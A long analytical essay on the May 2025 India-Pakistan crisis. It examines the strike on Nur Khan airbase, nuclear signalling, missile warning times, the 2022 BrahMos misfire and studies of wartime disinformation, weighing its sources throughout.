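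A former Indian military officer came close to confirming this in an interview with McClafferty, saying that hitting a base so close to a nuclear site was "in a sense a message" about India's ability to strike any part of Pakistan. Two other former Indian officers said that India had not intended to attack nuclear facilities. All three could be right, because a state can avoid hitting a headquarters and still want its enemy to notice how close the missiles came.

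But the interviewee was describing India's reach, and Bharti was talking about the capital. Neither said that India had meant to threaten the SPD in particular. An Indian planner could have chosen Nur Khan to show that no part of Pakistan was safe, without meaning to suggest that India might destroy the nuclear command. The target file for the base, or minutes of the meeting that approved the strike, would show whether planners discussed the SPD. Interviews with retired officers would be less reliable, because anyone who confirmed a nuclear threat would be admitting that India had taken an enormous risk.

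Clary thinks India was fully aware of the political implications of striking so close to Pakistan's political and military leadership. The analyst Ankit Panda had asked whether India was "knocking on the nuclear door", and Clary answered that it may have been knocking but was still "several doors away", which seems a fair description of the target. He adds that the available evidence cannot show whether Pakistan understood the message as India meant it.

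### A conventional strike with an unintended nuclear meaning

India could have known exactly where the SPD was and still misjudged how Pakistan would react. McClafferty therefore describes the strike both as deliberate escalation and as the crisis's most significant risk of inadvertent escalation. India chose to hit a base near the capital, but may not have realised that Pakistan could see the attack as a threat to its nuclear command. Clary likewise told Reuters that the strike may have looked more dangerous than India intended.

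There is little evidence that Pakistan saw it that way. Clary cites an NDTV report that Indian intelligence had intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared more strikes, this time on its command systems. The report came from the Indian side, which benefits if Pakistan appears frightened, and NDTV's sources released no recordings. "Command systems" could also mean the Pakistani air force's own network.

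Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters that the attack on Nur Khan, "close to our capital", had left Pakistan no option but to retaliate. He did not mention the SPD. Asked about international alarm over nuclear weapons, he replied, "There was no such concern." His answer proves little by itself, because he had good reason to deny any panic over the arsenal. But saying that India had threatened Pakistan's nuclear command could have helped persuade other countries to restrain India, and Dar did not say so.

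His claim about retaliation is also doubtful. India says Pakistani missile attacks began after 01:40, an hour before Subhan heard the first explosion. On the evening of 9 May, Pakistan's military spokesman had already promised India an answer "in our own timing". Pakistan insists that it struck only after India did. Time-stamped radar tracks from either country could settle the order. McClafferty's chronology gives 01:40 as the start of the Indian strikes and cites Clary among its sources, but Clary's paper gives 01:40 as India's time for the Pakistani attacks.

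Nur Khan was most likely a conventional target that India chose partly for its location. India may have meant the strike as a threat to the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, but the public record contains no Indian order to make such a threat and no first-hand Pakistani account of receiving one.

### What thirty interviews can show

McClafferty conducted 30 online interviews with experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from India and Pakistan. The British government funded the project. The interviews show how people close to policy understood the crisis afterwards, and McClafferty compares their accounts with official statements and press reports.

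However, she cites only former Indian officers on the intent behind the Nur Khan strike. One was confident that Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons because "if you go nuclear it is going to affect both sides equally badly". She writes that to Pakistan the strike "could have" looked like a demonstration that India could decapitate its nuclear command, citing the *New York Times*. The passage therefore describes what American officials thought Pakistan might fear, and it would be a mistake to cite it as testimony from Pakistanis.

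In the interviews, Indians tended to believe the crisis had proved there was room for conventional attacks beneath the nuclear threshold, while Pakistanis tended to believe their retaliation had closed that room. Some Pakistanis also feared that India was seeking "escalation dominance", the ability to hit harder at every stage until Pakistan had to give way. One interviewee called the mismatch between the two sides' views "one of the most alarming elements" of the crisis. Another warned that the next confrontation would start from the point the two countries had reached on 10 May. If both interviewees are right, an Indian planner may treat Nur Khan as an established target next time, while a Pakistani commander may treat a second strike there as the start of further escalation.

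McClafferty also classifies the crisis using a scheme by the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald. The scheme sorts crises by how much reason either side has to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation.

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot fully control it |
|---|---|---|
| Little reason to use nuclear weapons first | Stability-instability: both feel safe enough to fight a limited war | Brinkmanship: each hopes the other will back down from a shared danger |
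| Strong reason to use them first | Staircase: leaders climb deliberately towards nuclear use | Firestorm: fear of being hit first drives rapid escalation |

She places May 2025 in the stability-instability box, with elements of brinkmanship if Pakistan feared pre-emption at Nur Khan. But fear of losing the nuclear command would both weaken control and give Pakistan a reason to use its weapons while it still could. If Pakistan's leaders had truly expected decapitation, the crisis would have been moving towards the firestorm box, the most dangerous of the four. The classification therefore depends heavily on whether they held that fear, and the interviews offer less evidence on this than on any other point.

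### When Washington became alarmed

Many accounts, including Kimball and Liang's, follow the *New York Times* in linking American fears of nuclear war to the strike. Clary shows that the first alarm, at least, came before the strike. CNN's sources said that "alarming intelligence" prompted Vice-President Vance to call Modi, a call he made about five hours before the first explosion at the base.

The dates are easy to confuse because Washington was nine and a half hours behind India. When the strike took place on 10 May in South Asia, it was still the afternoon of 9 May in Washington.

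| Indian time | Washington time | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May, 00:30 | 8 May, 15:00 | Fox News airs an interview in which Vance calls the war "none of our business" | The broadcast |
| 9 May, evening | 9 May, morning | "Alarming intelligence" arrives; Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio discuss a call to Modi with Trump | American officials to CNN; a source to Reuters |
| 9 May, about 21:30 | 9 May, about noon | Vance calls Modi | American officials |
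| 10 May, after 01:40 | 9 May, after 16:10 | Pakistani missile attacks on Indian airbases | Indian briefing |
| 10 May, 02:39 | 9 May, 17:09 | First explosion at Nur Khan | Subhan, to Reuters |
| 10 May, 08:00 | 9 May, 22:30 | Reuters reports that Pakistan has called an NCA meeting | Pakistan's military |
| 10 May, about 08:30 | 9 May, about 23:00 | The State Department announces that Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief | The announcement |

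Reuters' sources also said that American officials were seriously concerned before the strike, although some of these sources may be the same officials who spoke to CNN. The simplest way to reconcile the reports is that officials were already worried when India hit Nur Khan, and the strike worried them more. The *New York Times* may have described this increase in concern as though it were the start of it.

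Clary considers whether the undisclosed intelligence may have concerned preparations to launch Pakistan's Fatah missiles. He doubts that these would have been enough to cause the reaction, because American analysts had recently watched short-range ballistic missiles in use in Ukraine and the Middle East. A change in Pakistan's nuclear readiness would explain the reaction better. Pakistan appears to have made such changes in some past crises mainly so that the Americans would notice.

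McClafferty cites another explanation from the *Wall Street Journal*, that American intelligence suggested India had launched a BrahMos at Pakistan on 9 May. If she is using the date in Washington, the missile could have been part of the attack on the airbases, perhaps even the strike on Nur Khan, and the *Journal*'s report would describe the later alarm. It is also unclear why this BrahMos caused such fear, since debris suggests that India had already used the missile on 7 May. The time stamp on the original intelligence report would show which alarm it belongs to.

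Two former officials have since given accounts that put the events in a different order. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, writes that the American assessment changed as Washington picked up reports that Pakistan was scheduling an NCA meeting, and then describes Vance's call, but those reports appeared more than ten hours after the call. Yusuf, Pakistan's former national security adviser, and his co-author Zeb suggest that India sought Washington's help as Pakistan began to retaliate for the strikes on its airbases, and that the alarming intelligence arrived at the same time. Vance had called before those strikes. These may be honest mistakes about a confusing night, but each account favours the writer's own country, since Sood has a Pakistani nuclear gesture bringing in the Americans, while Yusuf and Zeb have India asking for rescue.

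### The meeting of the National Command Authority

Reuters, citing Pakistan's military, reported at 08:00 Indian time that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the NCA. Three hours later the defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told a television channel by phone that no such meeting had been scheduled. As defence minister he had a seat on the NCA, so he should have known if he had been invited.

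Later accounts differ on what happened. Yusuf and Zeb write that Sharif "cancelled" a meeting he had called. They cite Clary's paper and a news report of Asif's denial, but neither supports that word. Moeed Yusuf may have heard this from former colleagues, but he and Zeb do not claim that he did. Sood writes that Asif announced that no meeting had "taken place". This is weaker than what Asif said, and it would be true whether or not Sharif had called one.

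The military may have announced a real meeting that Sharif dropped once a ceasefire looked possible. Clary leans towards this explanation, suggesting that Pakistani leaders wanted more time to negotiate. Alternatively, the announcement itself may have been the purpose. Michael Kugelman, a South Asia specialist, told Reuters that it "may also have been an indirect call for external mediation". Or the army and the civilian government may have failed to coordinate. Invitations, travel orders for the members or the prime minister's diary for that morning would help to show which explanation is right.

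The NCA met in 2019 but issued no statement, and in 2025 Pakistan publicised a meeting that apparently never happened. A count of NCA meetings, used as a measure of nuclear danger, would therefore include 2019 but not 2025, while a count of public announcements would include both. An automated news tracker could also err if it stored the 08:00 alert without linking the denial to it.

The announcement may have led the Americans to act sooner. The State Department published its note on Rubio's call with Asim Munir, the army chief, about half an hour after the Reuters report. Clary thinks the announcement may have prompted the call. But a source told Reuters that Rubio had been telephoning both sides into the early morning, so he may have spoken to Munir before the news broke or been about to call him anyway. Knowing the time of the call would narrow this down, but the published note does not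 give it.

### Two verdicts on the nuclear danger

In June 2025 Matt Korda of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged that strikes on "nuclear-related military infrastructure" and false reports had together "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". One of the best-known false reports was that India had bombed nuclear storage in the Kirana Hills, which the Indian Air Force denied. ThePrint's headline, *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025), strengthened Korda's "risked" to "nearly sparked". The institute's assessment a year later was calmer. According to Gujarat Samachar's *Global nuclear arsenal modernisation accelerates as arms control weakens*, it noted that the strikes had hit facilities believed to have nuclear-related roles, but that both sides had taken steps to prevent escalation.

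Yusuf and Zeb conclude that "No nuclear signalling of note took place", citing Clary. But Clary wrote that there was less overt nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises, and that the NCA announcement would have been the most overt example in this one. Yusuf and Zeb's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their own definition of signalling, which includes gestures meant to make an adversary or a third party de-escalate. An announcement that the nuclear command was about to meet fits that definition well, if Kugelman is right about its purpose.

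They also play down Pakistan's warning that it would use force "across the complete spectrum of National Power" in response to any diversion of its rivers. They call this a tangential reference and date it to 7 May, although the article they cite appeared on 24 April, before the fighting began. Kimball and Liang read the same words as a "not-so-veiled reference" to nuclear weapons. Sood, writing from the Indian side, counts the NCA episode as the only nuclear gesture of the crisis.

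The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Korda was assessing danger while Yusuf and Zeb were assessing nuclear signals. Inadvertent escalation can happen without anyone sending such a signal. Pakistan could have misread the strike on Nur Khan just as easily without signalling, and India would then have had less warning of the misreading. Korda's judgement is hard to test, however, because he gives no estimate of the risk and nobody has produced evidence that Pakistan readied its weapons because of the strike.

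Pakistan's conduct that morning is better evidence than either verdict. More than five hours passed between the first explosion at Nur Khan and the news of an NCA meeting, and three hours later the defence minister denied it on television. Leaders who believed that India was about to destroy their nuclear command would be unlikely to wait hours before calling a meeting and then not hold it. They could still have consulted by telephone or moved weapons unobserved. But if the American intelligence of 9 May concerned such movements, Pakistan had made them before India struck the base.

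## Classifying an incoming missile in seconds

In July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, told a television interviewer that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos missile flying towards Nur Khan airbase carried a nuclear warhead. "Any misjudgment in those critical moments could have led to a retaliatory strike," he said, as quoted in Outlook India's *Pakistan PM’s Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike*.

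Sanaullah is a politician and former interior minister. Pakistan's Cabinet Division lists him as adviser on political and public affairs and on coordination between the provinces, and Dawn reported on his appointment in April 2024 that he would hold the rank of a federal minister. Neither portfolio covers air defence or nuclear weapons, and he did not explain how he knew the figure. The figure also helped his argument, because according to The Week he went on to suggest that President Trump might have saved the world from disaster, which is more persuasive if disaster was close.

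Translations of the interview differ on who had to decide. In The Week's version it was the military, but in Business Today's (2025) it was the government. A radar crew might be able to classify a track in half a minute, but hardly anyone could also reach the prime minister by telephone in that time.

No officer in the chain of command appears to have publicly confirmed Sanaullah's figure. The closest to an official view is an essay for CISS, an Islamabad think tank, by Zahir Kazmi, a retired brigadier who advises the SPD on arms control. Kazmi writes that if Pakistan detected a BrahMos launch from a fighter assigned to India's nuclear command, it "cannot rule out a nuclear payload". He gives the decision time in minutes and does not repeat Sanaullah's figure, although it would have helped his argument.

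### How soon a radar can detect the missile

Geometry offers a rough test of the claim. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. The greatest distance at which a radar can detect it is about

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres, h₁ is the height of the radar antenna in metres and h₂ the height of the missile. The factor 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius, which engineers enlarge by a third in this calculation because the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards.

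For an antenna 20 metres up and a missile at 15 metres, the formula gives 34 kilometres. At 950 metres per second, roughly the speed of a BrahMos, the missile covers that distance in 36 seconds. With the same antenna and speed, Sanaullah's 30 to 45 seconds correspond to a missile flying about 6 to 35 metres above the ground. His figure therefore fits a missile flying very low towards a single radar near the target.

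Other combinations give very different answers. The table shows the limits set by the horizon alone, at the same speed throughout.

| Radar | Missile height | Horizon | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m mast | 10 m | 31 km | 33 seconds |
| 20 m mast | 15 m | 34 km | 36 seconds |
| Hilltop 500 m above the surrounding land | 15 m | 108 km | Just under 2 minutes |
| Aircraft at 9,000 m | 15 m | 407 km | About 7 minutes |
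| 20 m mast | 12,200 m (40,000 ft) | 474 km | Over 8 minutes |

According to Editorji (2022), a BrahMos can cruise as high as 15 kilometres and drop to 10 metres near the target. Kazmi mentions an upgraded land-based version that ends its flight in a steep dive, which would keep it above the horizon for almost the whole flight. Nobody has published a radar track of the missile that hit Nur Khan, so its height is unknown.

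An airborne radar would add the most warning time against a low-flying missile. Pakistan has Erieye radar aircraft, but it has not disclosed whether one was in a useful position that night. The 407 kilometres is also a maximum, since a small missile may return too weak an echo at that distance and hills can hide it. The missile's speed would make it easier to detect, because a missile closing at nearly a kilometre a second has a large Doppler shift, so the filter that removes ground echoes would not remove it.

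Sanaullah's figure cannot be the whole flight time. Rawalpindi is roughly 85 kilometres from the nearest stretch of the Line of Control, so even a missile launched right beside the line would have flown for about a minute and a half, and one launched from 300 kilometres away for more than five minutes. The figure might be the time left after a radar near the base detected the missile or after someone identified it as a BrahMos, or it might be a guess.

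If it was the first of these, a radar that turns once every ten seconds would have recorded the missile only three or four times before impact, at points nearly ten kilometres apart. The first echo could have been noise. By the time a second and third had confirmed a fast object on a steady course, the crew would have had perhaps 15 seconds left.

Ballistic missiles fly faster but would probably leave more time, because they climb far above the horizon soon after launch. Lewis estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and an Indian Pralay would reach Islamabad in less than six. Flatter trajectories would shorten both times. Scientific American gives five to ten minutes for an Indian missile to reach Pakistan's capital, nuclear command posts or bases, compared with about 30 minutes between the United States and Russia. Lewis thinks it extremely unlikely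 that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile did. If he is right, a better radar would help officers on duty take shelter or alert other bases, but it would not give political leaders time to choose a response.

### The BrahMos that crossed the border in 2022

Pakistan has published its tracking data for one BrahMos missile, which India launched by accident on 9 March 2022. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight from official statements and other public evidence. Pakistan's air force detected the missile near the Indian town of Sirsa at 18:43:43 Pakistani time. The missile flew south-west for 70 to 80 kilometres, turned north-west, crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29.

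Pakistan therefore tracked the missile for 6 minutes and 46 seconds, nine times as long as Sanaullah's upper figure. It could do so because the missile flew high. Air Vice Marshal Tariq Zia said at a briefing the next day that the air force had detected it 104 kilometres inside India at 40,000 feet (Dawn, 2022). A BrahMos on a similar path in May 2025 would also have given Pakistan minutes of warning, provided Pakistan's radars were still working.

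A post from an Indian news outlet provides some independent support for the track. It described a "tremendous explosion" near the border at Sri Ganganagar at about 19:15 Indian time (18:45 in Pakistan), between the detection and the crossing. The explosion may have been a sonic boom.

Other details fit less well. Zia said the missile reached Mach 3, about 885 metres per second at that height, and flew 124 kilometres inside Pakistan in 3 minutes and 44 seconds. That distance and time give an average speed of only about 554 metres per second. The missile may have slowed as its fuel ran out, or Pakistan may have misjudged part of the path.

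Indian officials disputed the launch site, saying the missile had taken off near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan first detected it. The Federation of American Scientists considers this more likely because there is a known BrahMos base near Ambala but none near Sirsa. Reports of the briefing also differ on the missile's speed when Pakistan detected it. Kadidal and Gairola, in *Pakistan says missile launched from India lands in its territory*, give an initial Mach 1.3, which would be consistent with a missile that had just taken off. Dawn gives more than Mach 2.5, which would be consistent with one already well on its way from Ambala. If India is right, Pakistani radars missed about the first three minutes of the flight, and their operators mistook the place of first detection for the launch site.

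The early public reports were less accurate. People in Mian Channu first heard that a private aircraft, a trainer or a drone had crashed. Senior Pakistani officers believed that an Indian test shot had gone astray, according to The Caravan's *Playing with Fire* (2022), and Zia said that the missile had at first seemed to be heading for a firing range in Rajasthan. Software projecting the missile's path before it turned would also have predicted an impact inside India.

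Zia called the missile unarmed at the same briefing, while his staff were examining the debris. There is no evidence that anyone in Pakistan knew it was unarmed while it was in the air.

The military said it had not tried to shoot the missile down because its peacetime rules differ from those for a crisis. That may be true, but it would also be a convenient answer if the air force had been unable to hit the missile. Pakistan did take precautions. According to press reports cited by the Federation of American Scientists, it halted military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and kept frontline bases on alert until 14 March.

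Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites anonymous people familiar with the matter, who said that Pakistan had prepared to launch a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested "something was amiss". They did not say what had looked wrong, but several things could have. India had fired a single missile in peacetime, with no crisis to explain it and no second missile behind it. The missile hit neither a military target nor civilians, as Kimball (2022) notes in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*.

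Most of those reassuring signs came from the circumstances rather than the radar. If the same track had appeared at 2 a.m. on 10 May 2025, during a war in which India was already firing missiles, nobody would have had much reason to suspect an accident.

India did little to help Pakistan work out what had happened. It did not use the hotline between the two armies' senior commanders, according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, although its air force moved to shut down the missile systems. India took two days to admit the launch. During that time, Indian embassy officials in Washington dismissed Pakistan's account as a fabrication, a congressional staffer told The Caravan. The officials may not have known it was true.

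India first blamed a technical malfunction and later its own officers. Janes reported in August 2022 that an air force inquiry had found that three officers departed from standard procedure. According to Firstpost's *IAF officer approaches Delhi High Court against defence ministry, Air Force Chief*, they had failed to make sure that crews disconnected the combat connectors of the missiles on a mobile launcher. The Federation of American Scientists points out that India had just agreed to sell the BrahMos to the Philippines for about $375 million, so it had a commercial reason to blame human error rather than a faulty missile. When one of the dismissed officers went to court, the government argued that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. The government had an interest in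 stressing the danger because it was defending the dismissal, but the admission was also embarrassing.

### Why a track does not reveal the warhead

Sensors can establish a good deal about a missile in flight, but none of it settles what is in the nose.

| Measurement | What it suggests | Why the warhead stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and height | The type of missile | A dual-capable missile can fly the same way with either warhead |
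| Path | A likely target | A cruise missile can turn, and a command post could attract either kind of attack |
| Origin | The base, ship or aircraft that fired | One unit may have both conventional and nuclear tasks |
| Number | A lone shot or a salvo | One missile could be an accident, a conventional strike or an attempt to kill the leadership |

A nuclear warhead emits some radiation, but detectors can pick it up only from metres away, so they cannot identify a warhead on a missile tens of kilometres away. The Express Tribune's *BrahMos misadventure*, an opinion piece about the 2022 launch, argues that any available detection system would have difficulty determining what an incoming missile is armed with. This understates the problem, because the radar echo does not contain that information and faster processing cannot extract it.

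In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) treat this as a general danger of dual-capable weapons, and they list India and Pakistan among the five countries that have such missiles in service. Sources disagree about whether the BrahMos is one of them. The Federation of American Scientists found no public evidence that it can carry a nuclear weapon and notes that US Air Force intelligence lists it as conventional. Kazmi argues that its payload of 200 to 300 kilograms is enough for a compact Indian nuclear warhead, and that India has assigned Su-30 fighters armed with the missile to its Strategic Forces Command.

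Kazmi's argument shows that a nuclear BrahMos would be possible, not that India has built one. A warhead of the right weight still has to fit the missile's body and survive its flight. He works for the organisation that would gain most from foreign pressure on India to restrict the missile, and his position is not quite consistent. He praises Pakistan for stating clearly which of its missiles are nuclear, but concludes that it needs to "maintain calibrated strategic ambiguity". Still, Pakistani officers will classify the missile according to what they believe about it. If they have been taught that a BrahMos might be nuclear, India's assurances will not make its track any easier to classify.

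Sanaullah's account is missing a step, because a wrong classification is dangerous only if someone acts on it before the missile lands. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, so officers would have learned of their mistake within a minute, when the missile hit. Outside analysts believe Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles, in which case nobody could have fired a nuclear missile in 45 seconds. But an officer could have ordered the weapons out of storage or told other bases to expect a nuclear attack, and such orders can be hard to recall if communications fail. Those orders could have led to the "full-scale nuclear conflict" he described, but more slowly and with less certainty.

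### What a 99% accurate classifier would get wrong

Suppose that an air force nevertheless had a program that sorted incoming missiles into nuclear and conventional. It recognises 99% of the nuclear ones and raises a false alarm for 1% of the conventional ones. Suppose also that one missile in 1,000 is nuclear. Then

P(nuclear | alert) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

If 100 of 100,000 missiles are nuclear, the program flags 99 of them as nuclear, along with 999 of the 99,900 conventional missiles. Only 99 of its 1,098 nuclear alerts are correct, or about 9%.

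If India fires 20 conventional missiles in one night, and the program has a 1% chance of mistaking each one for a nuclear missile, the chance of at least one false nuclear alert is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they might not be. Twenty missiles of the same type on similar paths will give the program similar data, so it could classify all of them correctly or raise several false alarms together. Commanders might then mistake repeats of the same error for independent confirmation of a nuclear attack.

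The program would be more useful when it did not raise an alert. With the same figures, the absence of an alert lowers the chance that a missile is nuclear from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000, which could somewhat reassure an officer who already thought the attack was conventional.

The share of alerts that are correct depends on the proportion of incoming missiles that are nuclear, which nobody knows. If one missile in ten were nuclear, about 92% of the alerts would be correct. If it were one in 100,000, about 0.1% would be. Before Nur Khan, India had been hitting Pakistan with conventional weapons for three days, which suggests a very low proportion. But a frightened commander who thought the war had just changed might disregard those three days, and no calculation could prove him wrong before he had to decide.

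The 99% figure is also far higher than anyone should expect. If a nuclear BrahMos and a conventional one produce the same track, the program will flag both equally often, and an alert would leave the chance that the missile was nuclear at 1 in 1,000. To do better, the program would have to infer India's intentions from clues such as the target, the unit that fired or the number of missiles. In a 2025 paper on military AI, SIPRI warns that predictive systems may do well at problems governed by physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, but fail when they have to infer intentions from actions.

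Testing such a program would be close to impossible. To be 95% confident that it detects at least 99% of nuclear missiles, a developer would need to test it on about 300 nuclear cases without a miss. Showing that it gives fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 conventional missiles would take about 3,000 conventional cases without an error. Recent wars might supply the conventional tracks, if their owners would share them. But no country has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile at an enemy, so there are no real nuclear cases. Developers could simulate them, but they would have to guess how India would conduct a nuclear attack, and the program would learn to recognise attacks that fit that guess.

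Even the 2022 launch would be hard to use, because developers would have the same trouble labelling it that they would have with the missile threats of 2019. India's inquiry called it an accident, but six months after the launch Khalid Kidwai, the former head of the SPD, told a workshop in Islamabad that "the launch was no accident", according to The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*.

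## False reports during the May 2025 fighting

Officers trying to identify missiles in May 2025 had radar, but most other people followed the fighting on phones and television, where false reports spread from the first night. Several organisations have since collected examples of these reports. They have learned a lot about what circulated, less about how common the false reports were, and almost nothing about whether anyone in command acted on them.

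### What four studies counted

Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 posts from X, Facebook, YouTube and Instagram for *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, a report for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a think tank in Washington. They took their search terms from stories that fact-checkers had investigated. Of the 437 posts they examined on X, 179 (41%) came from verified accounts, and only 73 (17%) carried a Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate. They give views for individual posts but no total. The highest they give is 9.6 million, for an AI-generated picture of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi, which had no note. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the count doesn't measure how many different people saw the picture or believed it.

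BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, published 101 fact-checks in May 2025, 69 of them about the conflict, according to its own count in *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025).

*Missiles and misinformation* (2025), by the British research group ISD, presents cases of false claims on X. The researchers picked claims that news reports or official statements had contradicted between 6 and 11 May, then looked for the posts with the most engagement. Typical false posts therefore probably reached far fewer people than the ones in the report.

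In August 2026 the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation, published the widest comparison of platforms, *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*. Khan, Khan and colleagues recorded about 1,100 posts on six platforms, including 275 on X. Their total includes hate speech and sexualised AI pictures of women as well as false claims, so it is not a count of false reports. Most of the posts came from Indian accounts, but CSOH supplied the Indian data, so the balance may partly reflect how much material each team gathered. Because they share data, the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

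None of these organisations drew a random sample. CSOH started from stories that fact-checkers had noticed, so its 17% figure does not apply to false posts on X in general. None of the four studies covered private WhatsApp groups. Totals can also mislead when one source accounts for most of them. In the Digital Rights Foundation's list of popular YouTube channels, a business coach's channel has 48.5 million views, while the other 16 together have about 350,000.

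The Digital Rights Foundation's team collected about 1,100 posts, which it chose because they were harmful. A random sample of that many posts about the conflict would have been enough to estimate the share that was false to within three percentage points. The team acknowledges that it did not try to measure how common disinformation was or how it affected public opinion. It nevertheless concludes that disinformation had brought the two countries "to the edge of miscalculation", which its data cannot establish.

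### AI-made pictures, old footage and game clips

Only BOOM published shares for different kinds of material.

| Study | AI-made | Old or unrelated footage | Game clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSOH | Examples only | "Most dominant" technique among Indian posts, no figure | Examples only |
| BOOM | 13 of 101 fact-checks | 64.4%, or 65 of 101 | Found, not counted |
| ISD | Two deepfakes | Several cases | One case |
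| Digital Rights Foundation | Examples only | Examples only | Examples only |

BOOM's 13 AI items were seven videos, three images and three deepfakes, which imitate a real person's face or voice. Its figures for old material and AI are shares of all 101 fact-checks, including 32 unrelated to the conflict. Even if all 32 concerned old material, so did at least 33 of the 69 conflict items (48%). At most 13 of the 69 (19%) involved AI. Old material was therefore at least two and a half times as common as AI in BOOM's fact-checks on the conflict.

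The items BOOM fact-checked may not be representative of what people saw. Fact-checkers can often expose old footage by finding an earlier copy. An AI-made picture has no earlier copy, so they have to find flaws in it or compare it with the real place, and some AI fakes may have gone undetected as a result. On the other hand, editors may have chosen AI items more often because they were new and interesting.

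False reports often used old footage. One video that supposedly showed damage at Nur Khan airbase came from Khartoum airport, and BOOM identified it from the word "Sudan" on an aircraft's tail. India's ruling party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), shared film of Iranian missiles hitting an Israeli airbase as if it showed Indian strikes. Video game clips also reached large audiences. On 8 May an official Pakistani government account posted a montage that included a scene from *Arma III*. According to ISD, the montage had 2.4 million views, and a Community Note took more than 20 hours to appear.

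It is usually hard to prove that someone knew a report was false, but some accounts openly endorsed spreading false reports. During the fighting, The Jaipur Dialogues, an Indian account with more than 460,000 followers, wrote: "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." CSOH, which recorded the post, found that a few days later the account circulated a forged Pakistani letter about a radiation leak.

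### How two false stories reached television

At about 11 p.m. Indian time on 8 May, a Hindu nationalist account wrote on X that the "entire port" of Karachi was "in ashes". The post gained 2 million views in four days. Other accounts posted images to support the claim, including footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia, which gained 2.9 million views, and old publicity photographs of the Indian aircraft carrier *Vikrant*. ISD found at least ten Indian news channels that reported an attack on the port based on such posts. It gives no broadcast times, so some channels may have reported the story before the posts spread. Several outlets illustrated the story with a picture of a 2023 naval drill, and Kiren Rijiju, an Indian cabinet minister, shared one of their posts.

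On 9 May the port's account announced "heavy damage following a strike by India". The port said hackers had taken over the account. Anyone who doubted the television reports and checked the port's account would have seen them apparently confirmed.

According to South Asian Voices, the Indian navy later said that it had prepared to strike Karachi but never did. A Pakistani officer who heard that night that the navy had struck the city could not have dismissed the report as absurd, because India had been ready to attack, though he could have checked it by telephoning the port.

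The other story began on 8 May with an altered video of Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, Pakistan's military spokesman. Somebody had changed the sound on 2024 footage of him so that he seemed to admit the loss of two JF-17 fighters. Khan and colleagues at CSOH found that an Indian journalist and the television channel Sudarshan News had shared the video. By 14 May the most popular copy that ISD found had about 825,000 views and no Community Note.

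The forger had chosen the words well, because a spokesman who admits his own side's losses is normally more believable than one who claims victories. X responded more firmly to a fake video of President Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" if it attacked India, adding a note within a day. ISD suggests that famous faces are easier for users and detection tools to judge. During a crisis, however, a fake of an army spokesman could do more harm.

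Some stories also started with officials. Early on 8 May, Pakistan's information minister, Atta Tarrar, announced that Indian posts on the Line of Control had raised white flags, and Pakistan released a date-stamped video. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) reports that Indian users tried to discredit the video with pictures from a different one. The fake rebuttal would have misled anyone trying to check Tarrar's claim, but it is not evidence that the claim was true.

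Some false reports resembled the events that started both crises. Aaj Tak, ABP News and other Indian outlets reported a suicide attack in Rajouri by "terrorists from Pakistan", which Indian authorities never confirmed. If leaders had believed that story for a few hours, they might have felt pressure to retaliate again.

### The estimate that false news took up 15% of the effort

On 31 May 2025 General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, told a conference in Singapore that the military had spent about 15% of its time countering false reports. Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Narratives Consumed 15% of Army's Time During Operation Sindoor* gives the figure as 15% of the army's "operational bandwidth", while StratNews Global's *India had full op clarity and autonomy says CDS Chauhan* gives it as nearly 15% of "operational time". The figure would be surprisingly low if Chauhan meant press officers,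 but serious if he meant his senior commanders, who would have lost about 14 of the 96 hours in four days.

Chauhan did not explain how he reached the number, and he used the same speech to call for a dedicated information-warfare branch, which a large figure would help to justify. The number could be checked against staff logs. Press accounts differ on who was to blame for the false reports. The *Deccan Chronicle* says most came from Pakistan, but The Wire's *Armed forces diverting resources to fight misinformation is a matter of concern* points to "many from within" India. The Karachi story supports The Wire's account, since the posts, the television channels and the minister were all Indian.

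### Comparison with 2019

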